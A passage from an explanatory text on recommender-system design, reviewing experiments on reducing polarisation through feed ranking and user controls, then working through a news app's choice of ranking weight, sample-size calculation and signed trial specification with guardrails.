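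People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with unchanged feeds, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Reducing these posts also made people less angry and sad while using X, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though the experiment was too small to rule out effects large enough to matter to a platform.

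In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking methods, three chosen through a competition and two of their own. The test ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. Polarisation here means how much better people feel about their own party than about the other.

| Method | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
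|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
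| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, and the combined estimate was −0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. One result significant at the 5 per cent level among ten planned outcomes would be weak evidence alone, but the earlier experiment on X makes it more believable. However, the team's own post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that only 3,739 people answered the final survey and that the weekly questions inside the feed showed no effects.

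That title and the paper's subtitle slightly overstate the results. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, but it fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant, and that their changes may have removed posts people valued. A platform that adopted Add News would therefore make people's experience a little worse to improve relations between parties. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on experiences, so it seems the better candidate for another trial.

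The extension worked only on desktop computers, and politicians and publishers had no reason to change their writing to suit a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. That is plausible, but publishers might also learn what wording makes a classifier rate a post as compassionate.

### Letting users decide

Designers can also let people choose for themselves. Tubefilter (2025) reported in December that Instagram was letting users adjust the topics in their Reels, and that X and YouTube had similar tools. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes third-party tools that let Bluesky users build complete ranking rules from topics, keywords and authors.

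On most of the platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, only a few per cent of users used any such control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. The default therefore determines most people's feeds, however many controls the company adds.

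Controls may also do little for those who use them. Mozilla Foundation's *Meager and Inadequate* reports a randomised test of four kinds of feedback on YouTube, such as "Not interested", in which each slightly reduced unwanted recommendations but people still received many. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok accounts under controlled conditions and found that "Not Interested" was the most effective signal but hard to find. Many feeds filled up with the unwanted topic again once the accounts stopped sending negative feedback. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports a small study of Bluesky controls in which ten participants cared more about being able to check and correct the results than about the number of controls.

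Controls that few people use can still improve ranking for everyone. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would click the small X that hides a post. Using these predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. The risk is that groups can organise to hide or report posts by people they oppose.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

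In an online discussion, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone could measure whether a recommender served its users' interests. The engineer was certain that people would prefer Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, but saw no way to tell whether either service was doing anything wrong without a better measure. Few viewers rate what they watch. If people cancelled more often after Netflix recommended what they said they wanted, it would be unclear whether their statements or their cancellations reflected their real preferences. The engineer also thought Netflix's interests should match those of people who pay for what they want, because it earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time.

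Someone in the same discussion replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because these kept them watching longer than they wanted. Beating a random selection is a weak test. The argument about subscriptions is better, but a subscription shows only that the whole service is worth its price, since a person can reasonably keep paying for Netflix and still regret watching a third episode every night.

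Researchers can get closer to an answer by having people use each version of a feed for a month and then choose which to keep. People would be making a better-informed choice than a click, and they would be choosing between whole feeds rather than rating single items, but the choice still wouldn't reveal harm to anyone else.

Companies can also game surveys. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted to make. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Comparing the answers with those measures may have been a sensible way to check the question, but choosing the question for that match meant the company couldn't present the answers as independent public support for demoting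 misinformation.

Ranking by social values raises the worry that researchers or companies will impose their own. Opposing a bipartisan deal, for instance, is a legitimate political position that such a ranking could demote. Piccardi and colleagues limited the problem by moving posts down only if they had at least four hostile features. Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, told Northeastern University that they chose not to delete posts because of concerns about censorship. But moving a post down has much the same effect as deleting it if nobody scrolls far enough to see it. A platform can't avoid the problem by keeping an engagement ranking, because that imposes priorities too. It can publish its weights, name the people who chose them and let users switch the adjustment off.

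### The news app chooses a weight

The invented news app, which maximised clicks and ended up showing nothing but light pieces, can now have a better objective. Suppose its models make these predictions about one reader:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of answering "yes, worth my time" |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Item B | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The app ranks items by

$$\text{score}=P(\text{click})+w\,P(\text{worth}).$$

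Item B comes first when $0.15+0.60w>0.30+0.20w$, that is, when $w>0.375$. Showing B instead of A to 100 such readers loses 15 clicks and gains 40 items that readers find worthwhile. Data can supply those two numbers, but somebody has to decide whether the exchange is good. The weight is a value judgement, even if an engineer chooses it by testing which value brings in the most revenue.

Weak predictions reduce the influence of the survey. If the model is trained on so few answers that it predicts 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, B comes first only when $w$ exceeds 1.5. Collecting more answers is better than raising the weight to compensate, which would misstate how many clicks the app's developers are willing to give up.

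The app also has to find out whether the new ranking works. Suppose readers currently find 60 per cent of items worthwhile, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 62 per cent. With a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and 80 per cent power, the standard formula that Chou uses gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times2\times0.6\times0.4}{0.02^2}\approx9{,}400$$

answers in each group. If 5 per cent of people respond, the app must ask 188,000 people per group. If keen readers answer four times as often as occasional ones, as in the earlier example, correcting for this raises the requirement by about half, to roughly 14,000 answers from 280,000 people per group. An app with a million readers can manage that. One with 50,000 readers could look for a rise to 66 per cent instead, which takes about 1,050 answers per group before any correction.

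### The complete specification

The head of product and the editor sign this document before the team collects survey answers. The readers' editor, who handles complaints and doesn't report to the head of product, keeps a copy.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | The system chooses which 100 published items each adult reader sees today, and in what order. It does not choose notifications or what the newsroom covers. The head of product has the final say. |
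| Goal and construct | Readers should feel that the app was a good use of their time. The construct is how worthwhile an item is in the reader's own considered judgement. |
| Target variable | A "yes" to "Was this worth my time?", asked about a random item that appeared on the reader's screen, whether or not the reader opened it. |
| Score | The chance of a click plus 0.5 times the chance of a "yes". The editor and the head of product chose 0.5 because they would give up one click for two worthwhile items. |
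| Success criterion | After a 12-week trial against the current feed, the corrected share of "yes" answers is higher by a statistically significant amount. |
| Guardrails | Every feed contains at least 40 in-depth reports. The trial must rule out a fall of more than 1 percentage point in the share of readers still using the app at week 12, and a fall of more than 4 points in "yes" answers from occasional readers. |
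| Data to collect | 14,000 answers per group, with response rates for keen and occasional readers. One place in each feed goes to an item picked at random from everything published that day. Each quarter, 300 readers go through the previous day's feed with an interviewer. |
| Stopping rule | Nobody declares success before week 12. The trial ends early if the share of readers still using the app falls by more than 3 points. After two failed trials, the team stops adjusting the ranking and reconsiders the target. After a launch, 2 per cent of readers keep the old feed for a year. If more of them are still reading at the end, the old feed returns. |
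| Changes | The question, weight and limits may change only between trials, with a written reason that refers to the goal. The readers' editor can refuse. Old and new questions run side by side for a month. The app keeps every version, and this one expires after a year. |

The survey asks about unopened items because people can be interested in an item without clicking on it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes newsletter readers who only read the headlines, so their clicks don't reflect their satisfaction. The random place in each feed serves the same purpose as the lender's random loans, since without it the app would have no data on items its model had wrongly rejected.

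Each clause still leaves something uncovered:

| Clause | Guards against | Does not guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A feed score spreading to notifications | Reporters writing whatever the feed favours |
| Goal and construct | Clicks becoming the definition of value | Items that readers like but that mislead them or harm others |
| Target variable | Clickbait, and ignoring people who read only headlines | Items that win a "yes" by flattering readers' opinions |
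| Score | A weight that nobody admits to choosing | A weight that most readers would reject |
| Success criterion | Launching because clicks went up | Missing a real rise of 1 point, which would happen about seven times in ten |
| Guardrails | Light pieces crowding out reports, or keen readers gaining at others' expense | Forty thin reports, or a harm that nobody thought to measure |
| Data to collect | Keen readers outvoting the rest, and a model that never learns from its mistakes | Silent readers who differ from similar readers who answer |
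| Stopping rule | Ending the trial in a lucky week, and harm that takes months to appear | Harm that takes longer than a year or affects both groups |
| Changes | Lowering the standard after seeing the results | Managers and a readers' editor who all want the wrong thing |

The newsroom's reaction is probably the most serious gap, because the trial can't measure it. Both groups read the same articles, so if reporters start writing longer and emptier pieces to fill the 40 places, both feeds get worse and the comparison looks unchanged. The quarterly interviews might reveal the problem, since readers can say the reports have become dull. The editor could also have someone outside the newsroom grade a random sample of reports from before and after the launch, without knowing which are which.

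Accuracy needs separate protection because a reader may sincerely find a false article about a miracle cure worth the time, and the better the model predicts that answer, the more people the article will reach. The specification leaves accuracy to the newsroom's ordinary checks before publication. That is reasonable for an app that carries only its own journalism, but an app that let anyone post would need another guardrail.
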